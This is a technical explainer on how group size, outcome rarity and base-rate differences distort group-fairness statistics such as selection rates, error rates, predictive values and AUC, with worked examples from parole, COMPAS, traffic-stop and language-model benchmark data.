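# Class imbalance and outcome imbalance as confounds in group-fairness measurement

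## What is a fairness gap, and how can imbalance create one?

A fairness gap is a difference between two groups, such as women and men, in a statistic that describes how a predictive model treats them or how often its predictions about them are correct. Auditors compute these gaps for models that score defendants, loan applicants, job candidates and students, and they commonly read a large gap as a sign that the model works worse for one group. But these statistics also depend on how many people each group contributes to the data and how common the predicted outcome is in each group. A model that separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups can therefore still show a gap, and an imbalanced dataset can also hide one.

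### Two groups, two confusion matrices

An audit of yes-or-no predictions for two groups starts from eight counts. The counts below come from a hypothetical example in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), in which a tool predicts which of 2,500 people on parole will fail, for instance by being arrested again. Failure is called the "positive" outcome because it is the event the tool is meant to predict.

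| | Predicted to fail | Predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Women who failed | 300 (true positives, TP) | 200 (false negatives, FN) |
| Women who succeeded | 200 (false positives, FP) | 300 (true negatives, TN) |
| Men who failed | 600 (TP) | 400 (FN) |
| Men who succeeded | 200 (FP) | 300 (TN) |

The first two rows are the women's confusion matrix, which tabulates actual outcomes against the model's predictions, and the last two are the men's. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. Here it is 50% for women (500 of 1,000) and 67% for men (1,000 of 1,500). Each of the usual performance statistics is a ratio of counts from a single group's matrix.

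| Statistic | Meaning | Women | Men | Gap | Name of the "no gap" criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model labels positive, (TP + FP)/all | .50 | .53 | +.03 | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate | Share of actual positives that it labels positive, TP/(TP + FN) | .60 | .60 | 0 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | Share of actual negatives that it labels positive, FP/(FP + TN) | .40 | .40 | 0 | Predictive equality |
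| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of positive labels that are right, TP/(TP + FP) | .60 | .75 | +.15 | Predictive parity |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative labels that are right, TN/(TN + FN) | .60 | .43 | −.17 | Negative predictive parity |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right, (TP + TN)/all | .60 | .60 | 0 | Accuracy equality |

The names in the last column vary between papers. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, use "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires both true and false positive rates to match. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses "error rate balance" for much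 the same criterion as equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the positive outcome is the desirable one, such as paying back a loan. On parole, the desirable outcome is the negative one, so their criterion would apply to the people who succeed. Two papers can therefore report "equal opportunity" gaps that describe opposite halves of the table.

Authors also differ in how they calculate the gap. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (2024) writes every criterion as a ratio between groups, which would turn the +.15 above into 1.25. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) prefer differences, which stay between −1 and 1 and lead to division by zero less often. For three or more groups, the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness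 Metrics* uses the largest difference between any two.

Berk and colleagues made the men's matrix by doubling the first row of the women's, and they changed nothing else. The tool catches 60% of failures in either group and wrongly flags 40% of successes in either group. Yet its predictions of failure are right 75% of the time for men and 60% of the time for women, while its predictions of success are much less reliable for men. (Accuracy comes out equal only because the tool happens to be right about 60% of failures and 60% of successes alike.)

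Even more strangely, a perfect tool would have five times the selection-rate gap of the mediocre tool in the table. It would flag everyone who fails and nobody else, which means 67% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of 17 percentage points. *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that a perfect classifier cannot satisfy statistical parity when base rates differ.

The verdict can therefore depend on which measure an auditor uses, as it did in the well-known case of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, compared error rates and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed the same data, from Broward County in Florida, and found both that error rates differed between the groups and that the tool satisfied predictive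 parity.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Most models produce a score rather than a yes-or-no label, and someone chooses a threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. Every statistic in the table above is calculated at a single threshold. At a lower threshold, the model correctly flags more of the actual positives but also wrongly flags more of the negatives.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. Each possible threshold gives one point on the curve, whose height is the true positive rate and whose distance from the left edge is the false positive rate. For example, in a group of seven people, the three actual positives have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four actual negatives have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 flags two of the positives and one of the negatives, for a true positive rate of .67 and a false positive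 rate of .25. A threshold of 0.35 flags all three positives and two of the negatives, so the rates rise to 1 and .50.

The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, showed that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outranks a randomly chosen negative one. This makes the AUC easy to compute by hand. Three positives and four negatives form twelve pairs. The positive at 0.9 outranks all four negatives, the one at 0.7 outranks three, and the one at 0.4 outranks two. That is nine of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is .75. A tie would count as half a pair. A model that ranks at random has an AUC of .5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

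Changing the mix of outcomes among these seven people doesn't change the AUC, but replacing one positive case can change it a lot. If we duplicate each positive case, the base rate rises from 43% to 60%. There are now 24 pairs and 18 wins, so the AUC is still .75, but precision at the 0.6 threshold rises from two out of three to four out of five. If chance had instead put a different third positive in the original sample, with a score of 0.1 rather than 0.4, the AUC would fall to .58. With a score of 0.95, it would rise to .92.

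Fairness statistics based on whole ROC curves compare groups by either the difference between their AUCs or ABROCA, the total area between their curves.

### Three conditions, one word

"Imbalance" can refer to at least three properties of a dataset, and papers often run them together. Group imbalance means unequal numbers of people from each group. Outcome imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than the other. A base-rate difference means that the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Each can occur without the other two, as in these three made-up datasets of 1,000 people:

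| | Women (positives) | Men (positives) | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group imbalance only | 100 (50) | 900 (450) | 50% and 50% |
| Outcome imbalance only | 500 (25) | 500 (25) | 5% and 5% |
| Base-rate difference only | 500 (200) | 500 (300) | 40% and 60% |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because half of the people in the dataset are positive, so the overall outcome rate is balanced. The Broward County data come close to this pattern. Chouldechova reports that 51% of the 3,696 black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of the 2,454 white defendants. The overall rate is about 46%, which is close to balanced.

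In machine-learning papers, "class imbalance" usually means outcome imbalance, because a "class" is one of the outcomes the model predicts. Brzezinski and colleagues follow this usage, defining the imbalance ratio as the share of positives in the whole dataset and a separate group ratio as the share of people from the protected group. Neither ratio measures a base-rate difference. Amazon's documentation for SageMaker Clarify, its tool for checking models and data for bias, instead uses *Class Imbalance (CI)* for a measure of group sizes, the difference between the two groups' counts divided by their sum. CI would be .8 for the first dataset in the table and 0 for the second. Clarify measures base-rate differences separately, with the "difference in proportions of labels".

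*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "imbalance" to mean that people with the same true outcome get different risk scores depending on their group. Imbalance in this sense is itself a fairness gap that an audit could find, not a property of the data's make-up.

### What counts as a confound

In statistics, a confound is usually a third factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Here it means, a little more loosely, any feature of the data's make-up that changes a fairness statistic and that an auditor could mistake for a difference in how well the model works. *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) examines similar factors, including group size and the share of positives, that do not themselves introduce bias toward any group but can inflate or deflate the estimate of it.

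The confound obscures a genuine accuracy difference, which is a gap between groups in how well the model tells positives from negatives that would remain with unlimited test data and equal base rates. This is a narrower notion than unfairness. If a tool leads to more men than women being detained because more men reoffend, people may have good grounds to object to the additional detentions, but those detentions do not show that the tool is less accurate for men. Not every effect of imbalance is a confound, since imbalanced training data can make the model itself worse for the smaller group.

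Imbalance can produce a misleading gap by shifting the statistic's true value or by increasing sampling error without changing the true value. The true value is what an auditor would get from the whole population to which the model applies. Sampling error is the difference between that value and the one computed from the people in the test data. More data reduces sampling error but does not correct a shifted true value.

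A base-rate difference creates a gap by the first route. In the parole example, the predictive values differ because the men's matrix contains twice as many failures for the same number of successes. Multiplying all eight counts by a hundred would not change any of the ratios. A base-rate difference can affect selection rates, predictive values and usually accuracy. It does not affect true and false positive rates or the AUC if positives are equally easy to recognise in both groups, and so are negatives, but this condition often fails in practice.

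Group imbalance works by the second route. An auditor computes each group's statistic within that group, so the relative size of the groups cancels out. In a later example, Berk and colleagues compare 500 men with 50 women and note that the relative representation makes no material difference to their argument, which concerns proportions and not estimates. The one exception is when an auditor compares a group with the overall population instead of with the other group, as Choi and colleagues note some researchers do. Suppose the false positive rate is .40 in one group and .20 in the other. If the first group makes up half of the data, the overall rate is .30 and the gap between that group and the population is .10. If it makes up a tenth, the overall rate is .22 and the gap is .18, although the model is the same.

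Outcome imbalance that is the same in every group also produces gaps mainly through sampling error. If the groups have the same base rate and the same error rates, all the statistics match, so the imbalance cannot create a true gap by itself. It can, however, magnify one. Suppose a model correctly flags 60% of positives in both groups but wrongly flags 4% of negatives in one and 2% in the other. With a base rate of 50% in both groups, the positive predictive values are .94 and .97, a gap of 3 points. With a base rate of 5%, they are .44 and .61, a gap of 17 points.

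Fairness gaps are least reliable when group and outcome imbalance occur together, because the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in its denominator. If a sample of 1,000 people is 10% women and 5% of each group are positive, the women's true positive rate is calculated from five people. Even if the model's underlying true positive rate is 60% for both groups, there is about a one in six chance that the women's observed rate will differ from 60% by 40 percentage points or more. If the sample contains no positive women, their rate is zero divided by zero, so the gap can't be calculated.

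Much of the theory sets this problem aside. Hardt and colleagues ignore finite samples and treat the joint distribution as known, on the grounds that the necessary quantities can be estimated very accurately when group and outcome are "reasonably well balanced". Imbalanced data do not meet that condition. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a simulation in which 90% of people belonged to one group. In the fair benchmark, group membership had no influence on the outcome or the models. For all four classifiers, the paper's fairness index was higher in a deliberately unfair scenario than in that benchmark, the reverse of what the design implied. The paper attributes this to the severe group imbalance.

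Sampling error does not always average out over many audits, either. It can make a signed difference too high or too low, but an absolute difference, or the largest gap among several groups, can never fall below zero, so chance pushes it up. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that many common measures of group disparity are statistically biased estimators, meaning they are wrong on average, not just noisy. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) trace a further bias to the combinatorics of small counts, a particular concern when the groups differ greatly in size.

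Confidence intervals are the usual way to account for sampling error, but they don't show whether imbalance has shifted the true value. For the parole tool, an approximate 95% interval for the gap of .15 in positive predictive value runs from .10 to .20. With a hundred times as many parolees, the interval would narrow to .145 to .155, but an auditor would still be wrong to interpret the gap as a difference in accuracy.

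## What happens to threshold-based statistics when groups have different base rates?

Even with unlimited data, two groups with different base rates will differ on most threshold-based statistics, and simple algebra gives the size of each gap. Suppose that a model has a true positive rate (TPR) of .80 and a false positive rate (FPR) of .10 in both groups. Half of the people in group A are positive, compared with a tenth of those in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

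| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 80 | |
| False negatives | 100 | 20 | |
| False positives | 50 | 90 | |
| True negatives | 450 | 810 | |
| Selection rate | .45 | .17 | +.28 |
| Positive predictive value | .89 | .47 | +.42 |
| Negative predictive value | .82 | .98 | −.16 |
| Accuracy | .85 | .89 | −.04 |

An auditor who looked only at positive predictive values would think the model much worse for group B, while one who looked only at accuracy would think it slightly better.

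### Selection rates and accuracy

The model selects a share TPR of a group's positives and a share FPR of its negatives. If *p* is the group's base rate, then:

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

selection-rate gap = (TPR − FPR) × (*p*A − *p*B) = .70 × .40 = .28

The first factor, TPR − FPR, measures how well the model separates positives from negatives, so a better model has a larger gap. If the model's predictions were unrelated to the outcome, the factor would be 0 and so would the gap. For a perfect model, the factor is 1 and the gap equals the base-rate difference of .40.

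The four-fifths rule in US employment law, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, group B's selection rate is 38% of group A's, and with a perfect model it would be 20%.

Accuracy works the same way, with the true negative rate (TNR, or 1 − FPR) in place of the false positive rate:

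accuracy gap = (TPR − TNR) × (*p*A − *p*B) = (.80 − .90) × .40 = −.04

The model is right more often about negatives than about positives, and a larger share of group B is negative. In the extreme case, a model that labels everyone negative would be 50% accurate for group A and 90% accurate for group B, even though it treats everyone identically.

If the error rates differ too, the selection-rate gap has three parts. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive a general identity for score distributions, which for yes-or-no predictions becomes:

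selection-rate gap = *p*A × (TPR gap) + (1 − *p*A) × (FPR gap) + (*p*A − *p*B) × (TPR − FPR in group B)

A base-rate difference can hide a gap as well as create one, because its effect on selection rates can cancel the effect of unequal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. If the bank's model has a TPR of .70 and an FPR of .30 in both groups, it preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank could preselect 30% of each group by keeping the TPR at .70 and using an FPR of .10 for experienced workers and .26 for young ones. This would close the selection-rate gap, but young applicants who won't repay would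 be about two and a half times as likely to be preselected as experienced applicants who won't.

Guidance from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks organisations that use profiling to compare a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that this is equivalent to checking statistical parity, which compares selection rates across groups. They recommend that auditors examine base rates before relying on that check.

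### Predictive values

Positive predictive value (PPV) follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), and a positive label multiplies the odds that a person is positive by TPR/FPR:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × TPR/FPR

Here TPR/FPR is 8, so a positive label multiplies the odds by 8 in both groups. Group A's odds rise from 1 to 8, a probability of 8/9. Group B's odds rise from 1/9 to 8/9, a probability of 8/17. The resulting probabilities differ because the groups' base rates differ.

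Unlike the selection-rate gap, the gap in predictive values depends on both where the base rates lie and how far apart they are. With base rates of 90% and 50%, the difference is still .40 and the selection-rate gap is still .28, but the PPV gap falls from .42 to .10. With base rates of 10% and 5%, the selection-rate gap is under .04, yet the PPVs are .47 and .30. When an outcome is rare, even a small difference in base rates can therefore produce a large PPV gap.

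An outcome that is equally rare in both groups creates no gap by itself but can magnify an existing one, up to a point. Suppose that the TPR is .80 in both groups and the FPR is .10 in one and .12 in the other:

| Base rate in both groups | PPV with FPR of .10 | PPV with FPR of .12 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .889 | .870 | .02 | 1.02 |
| 10% | .471 | .426 | .045 | 1.11 |
| 1% | .075 | .063 | .01 | 1.19 |

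The difference between the two PPVs is largest at a base rate of about 12%, where roughly half of the positive labels are right. At lower base rates the difference shrinks because both PPVs approach zero, but their ratio keeps growing towards 1.2, the ratio of the false positive rates. A very rare outcome therefore makes the gap look better or worse depending on whether the auditor uses the difference or the ratio.

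### Which criteria can hold together?

The odds formula is a rearrangement of the equation that Chouldechova used to prove an incompatibility result: if base rates differ, an imperfect model can't have equal PPVs, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If the PPVs match, the left-hand side is the same for both groups. Since *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, TPR/FPR must differ as well. (The only escapes are a model that makes no false positives, since TPR/FPR is then undefined, and one that finds no true positives, since both sides of the formula are then zero whatever the base rate.)

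In the running example, raising group B's PPV to group A's .89 while keeping group B's TPR at .80 would require lowering its FPR from .10 to about .01. If the FPR stayed at .10, group B's PPV would reach only .53 even if the model found every positive in the group.

In the Broward County data for COMPAS, the odds of reoffending were about 1.04 for black defendants and .64 for white defendants. If the tool's PPVs and true positive rates had been equal for the two groups, its false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2019) reports ProPublica's actual false positive rates as 45% and 23%, a ratio of 1.9. The rest of the gap comes from differences in the true positive rates and PPVs. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while holding both PPVs at the white defendants'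 level of .59 would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that of the people with a score of .3, for example, 30% are positive.
- Positives have the same average score in both groups.
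- Negatives have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that all three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of positives and *x* the average score of negatives. In a calibrated group, the average score over everyone equals the base rate, so:

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

This rearranges to *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With base rates of 50% and 10%, *x* must equal 1 − *y* in group A and (1 − *y*)/9 in group B. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can be true only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

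*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a score that is calibrated by construction and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a threshold of .5, the PPVs are fairly close, at 73% and 69%, but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%. Error rates can differ like this even when the model is the best possible for both groups.

Equalising the error rates instead can give people who use the predictions a reason to treat the groups differently. In the running example, a person labelled positive has an 89% chance of actually being positive in group A and a 47% chance in group B. A judge who knows each person's group and detains only people who are more likely than not to reoffend would act on the label in group A and ignore it in group B. Morgan and Pass proved that, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is perfect, a model with nearly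 equal error rates will give some rational decision-makers who know each person's group a reason to treat the groups differently.

These are results about particular combinations of criteria, and other combinations are possible. Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, checked every combination of seven common criteria. Six are equality of selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, PPVs, negative predictive values (NPVs) and accuracy. The seventh, treatment equality, requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to match. They found that any two of the seven can hold together over some range of unequal base rates, and no four can. Of the 35 sets of three, only five are possible:

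| Three criteria | What they require when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR | Predictions unrelated to the outcome |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | A TPR equal to the TNR |
| TPR, PPV, treatment equality | Nothing beyond equal TPRs and PPVs |
| FPR, NPV, treatment equality | Nothing beyond equal FPRs and NPVs |
| PPV, NPV, accuracy | Base rates within a certain range |

The first combination is possible only with what Defrance and De Bie call an essentially random classifier, and other combinations limit how accurate the model can be. In the running example, if selection rates must match, a model that is perfect for group A has to select half of group B. Only a tenth of group B is positive, so the model's accuracy for that group can't exceed 60%.

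Smola and Smola conclude that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of three notions of fairness: equal score distributions overall (independence), equal score distributions among positives and among negatives (separation), and equal chances of being positive at every score (sufficiency). This is consistent with Defrance and De Bie's result, despite appearing to contradict it, because these notions are stricter. For yes-or-no predictions, separation covers both error rates and sufficiency covers both predictive values, so any two notions involve at least three of Defrance and De Bie's criteria.

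Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the groups' data differ in any way, a model can pass every criterion on an auditor's finite checklist and still violate another criterion. This is true even when base rates are equal. Equal base rates therefore remove the conflicts described above, but passing a finite list of tests still doesn't prove that a model is fair.

### Rebalancing the test set

Auditors sometimes rebalance test data by dropping or duplicating people. The effect depends on what they balance.

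Equalising the number of people in each group changes none of the expected values, though discarding data to do so increases sampling error.

Giving both groups the same base rate removes every gap in the running example. If the auditor drops 800 of group B's 900 negatives at random, its base rate rises to 50%. Its TPR and FPR stay the same on average, while its selection rate, PPV, NPV and accuracy all move to group A's values. This helps the auditor check whether the model separates outcomes equally well in both groups. The auditor can get the same numbers without discarding anyone by recalculating each statistic at a common base rate. In practice, though, more than half of group B's positive predictions would still be wrong, despite the new PPV of .89.

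Balancing outcomes across the whole dataset is riskier. The two groups together have 600 positives and 1,400 negatives. If the auditor drops negatives at random until 600 remain, the odds of being positive rise by the same factor in both groups, and the base rates become 70% and 21%. The base-rate difference grows from .40 to .49 and the selection-rate gap from .28 to .35, while the PPV gap shrinks from .42 to .27. Although the model is the same, balancing the test set makes it look less fair by selection rate and fairer by PPV.

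### An example from language models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the base-rate difference between men and women in *DecodingTrust*, an early benchmark for language models. They turned each record in Adult, a standard census dataset, into a sentence and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In their test sets of 200 people, the share of high earners was 0, 50 or 100 percentage points higher among men than among women.

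GPT-3.5's selection-rate gap rose from .17 to .31 to .46 across these test sets, and its accuracy rose from 63.5% to 68.5% to 73%. Wang and colleagues interpreted the growing gaps as evidence that the models were "intrinsically biased to certain groups".

The base-rate algebra predicts almost exactly this pattern for a model whose behaviour never changes. Suppose each test set had equal numbers of men and women, and of high and low earners. An accuracy of 63.5% on the first set implies that TPR − FPR averaged .27 across the two groups. The predicted gap for each of the other two sets is the initial .17 plus .27 times that set's base-rate difference, which gives about .31 and .44. The same reasoning gives accuracies of 68% and 72%.

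In the last and most extreme test set, the base rates differ by 1.0, which means every man is a high earner and every woman is a low earner. A perfect model would therefore select all the men and none of the women. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (1 + selection-rate gap)/2. GPT-3.5's gap of .46 gives 73% and GPT-4's gap of .71 gives 85.5%, both matching the reported accuracies. (The table with GPT-4's result labels the difference .5, but the GPT-3.5 figures beside it are the ones given elsewhere for 1.0.) Accuracy and the gap are thus the same measurement on different scales in this test set, though Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4's higher accuracy and larger gap as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They also reported gaps in equalized odds, which are undefined here because there are no high-earning women or low-earning men.

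The results with equal base rates are more informative because base rates can't explain the gaps that remain. GPT-3.5 still had a selection-rate gap of .17 between men and women, and GPT-4 had one of .21. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept base rates equal in the test set and varied them only in the 32 examples in the prompt. GPT-4's gap grew from .10 with balanced examples to .28 with the most imbalanced ones, an increase that the test set's make-up can't explain.

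Other researchers later adopted parts of this approach. *DemoShapley* (2024), a method for valuing the examples in a prompt, uses the same measure of base-rate differences and the same two fairness gaps. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of language-model benchmarks based on the EU's AI Act, includes the income test and scores models as 1 minus the average of the selection-rate gap and the equalized-odds gap. If base rates in the test data differ by .40, a perfectly accurate model scores .80, while a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 1.

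### What if the base rates are themselves unfair?

In the algebra so far, we have assumed that the recorded outcomes are accurate. But a base-rate difference may come from biased labels, in which case it can't be used to dismiss a gap between the groups' statistics.

Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 20%. A tool flags 80% of true reoffenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups, and being flagged doesn't affect who gets caught. The tool's true PPV is .89 in both groups. But when measured against the police records, its PPV is .71 in the first group and .36 in the second, and its false positive rate is .22 and .36. An auditor might wrongly attribute the PPV gap to a difference in reoffending and the false-positive gap to a fault in the tool.

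Chouldechova's analysis of COMPAS relies on recorded recidivism, which she notes may miss some reoffending. She cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so many people with no recorded reoffense may have reoffended. If the chance of being caught differs by race, the measured gaps could be misleading. Bargh and colleagues distinguish fairly objective labels, such as whether someone repaid a loan, from labels such as past hiring decisions, which may already include discrimination. Statistical parity has an advantage in the second case because it doesn't depend on the labels.

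Rebalancing doesn't correct biased labels, and it can make them harder to notice. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring by Sariola and colleagues. Their data came from a large audit study, a type of experiment in which researchers typically send employers applications that differ only in the trait of interest. After they equalised the base rates across groups, their classifiers appeared unbiased on conventional measures, but when they corrected the labels in the test data, an absolute disparity of 10% remained. Resampling can equalise the share of successful applicants in each age group, but applicants who were wrongly rejected are still labelled as unsuccessful.

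Even accurate labels can reflect injustice. The young workers in the mortgage example repay less often because they have lower incomes and less financial stability. If discrimination had caused a group's low incomes, the group's lower repayment rate would still be real. But a bank that rejected more of the group's members would add to their disadvantage, even if its model were equally accurate for every group.

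Base rates are also not necessarily fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models behaviour, such as complying with a rule, as a choice that responds to the incentives a classifier creates. A designer could then try to equalise the groups' base rates, which would remove the condition behind the incompatibility results. The paper finds that accounting for incentives introduces its own trade-offs.

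## Can error rates and AUC differ when the model is the best possible for every group?

Yes, a model's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC can differ between groups even when every risk score is exactly right, because all three depend on the spread of risk within each group. The base-rate algebra leaves out this dependence because it takes the true and false positive rates as given.

### Three groups with exactly correct scores

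Suppose a model's scores equal people's true risks, so that 90% of the people who score .9 turn out to be positive. No model with the same information could do better. The model labels everyone above .5 positive, and each of three groups has 1,000 people at just two levels of risk:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | 500 at .9, 500 at .1 | 500 at .6, 500 at .4 | 200 at .9, 800 at .1 |
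| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| True positives | 450 | 300 | 180 |
| False negatives | 50 | 200 | 80 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| True negatives | 450 | 300 | 720 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | .90 | .60 | .69 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | .10 | .40 | .03 |
| AUC | .90 | .60 | .83 |

Groups A and C contain the same two kinds of people, and the model treats each kind identically in both groups, but C has more low-risk people. One in ten low-risk people is positive, and the model misses all of these positives, so it misses 80 of C's 260 positives and 50 of A's 500. C also has more true negatives because of its low-risk people, so its FPR is lower. An auditor would therefore think the model worse for C when comparing TPRs but better when comparing FPRs. Positive predictive value, negative predictive value and accuracy are all .90 in both groups, which Defrance and De Bie's result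 allows.

If 1,500 more low-risk people joined group A, it would have C's mix of risks. Its TPR would fall from .90 to .69 and its FPR from .10 to .03, though no one's score or decision would change. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how this could happen in a court. Prosecutors might start enforcing minor drug laws, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence and whom judges release before trial. This policy arguably hurts black people, yet it would lower the FPR for black defendants, because the number of people wrongly detained would stay the same while the number of harmless defendants grew.

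Groups A and B have the same base rate and the same selection rate, so neither rate can explain the gaps in error rates and AUC between them. The gaps arise because the information available to the model barely separates positives from negatives in group B. This difference in accuracy is real, since it would remain with unlimited data, but retraining the model on the same information can't fix it.

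### The problem of infra-marginality

Economists first met this problem when testing for discrimination by human decision-makers. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. For example, if searches of black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are presumably searching black drivers on weaker evidence. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls the outcome test one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination.

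Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how the outcome test can fail. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The test would indicate bias against black drivers, although the officers apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

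The people "at the margin" are those whose risk is close to the threshold. Using a lower threshold for one group changes officers' decisions only about these people. Hit rates and error rates also reflect people further from the threshold, hence the term "infra-marginal".

The same statistics can fit opposite kinds of discrimination. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Officers may be searching red drivers at a risk of 30% and blue drivers only at 35%, which discriminates against red drivers. But if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers can produce the same four figures, and the discrimination is then against blue drivers.

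Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a "threshold test", which estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. A search rate and a hit rate alone can't determine the threshold, the mean risk and the spread of risk, so the test assumes that the risk distribution for each race in each police department combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. When they applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which concerns LinkedIn, applies the same reasoning to hiring. The average outcome of the people an employer hires depends on the employer's standard and on the distribution of qualifications in each group, which an auditor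 often can't observe.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* extends the argument to algorithms, using the Broward County data on COMPAS. Police there rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The paper fits its own model of that risk and supposes that judges detain everyone whose risk is above 25%. The FPR is much higher for black defendants, even though the AUC is also slightly higher for them, at .76 against .75. The FPR gap is therefore not a sign that the model has worse information about black defendants. The researchers closed the gap by making that information worse. They replaced the scores of low-risk and high-risk black defendants with their average, which made the two groups' FPRs equal but lowered the AUC to .57, barely better than chance.

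In an expanded version with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that the best decisions are "almost surely" incompatible with equal error rates, in a precise mathematical sense of that phrase.

### Four ways that groups can differ

An auditor could raise group C's base rate to A's 50% in two ways. Dropping negatives at random leaves C's TPR at .69 and its FPR at .03. Sampling equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk people gives C the same TPR and FPR as A. The right choice depends on why the base rates differ.

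Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish four basic ways in which groups can differ. "Features" are the information that the model could use about each person, apart from their group. The examples are hypothetical:

| | Same in both groups | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk for people with the same features | How common each feature is | One town has older residents than another, but people of the same age have the same risk of a heart attack |
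| Outcome shift | How common each feature is | Risk for people with the same features | Two classes study equally hard, but one takes the exam in a second language and passes less often |
| Label shift | Features of positives, and of negatives | Base rate | Flu is more common among nursery staff than office workers, but its symptoms are the same |
| Presentation shift | Base rate | Features of positives, of negatives or of both | An infection is equally common in old and young patients, but fewer of the old ones get a fever |

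The features contribute to the outcome in the first two cases, as age does to heart attacks, while the outcome produces the features in the last two, as flu produces a fever. Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

Groups A and C are an example of covariate shift. The Broward County data contain some outcome shift, since women and men with the same COMPAS score had different risks. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that among people with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of women and more than 60% of men reoffended.

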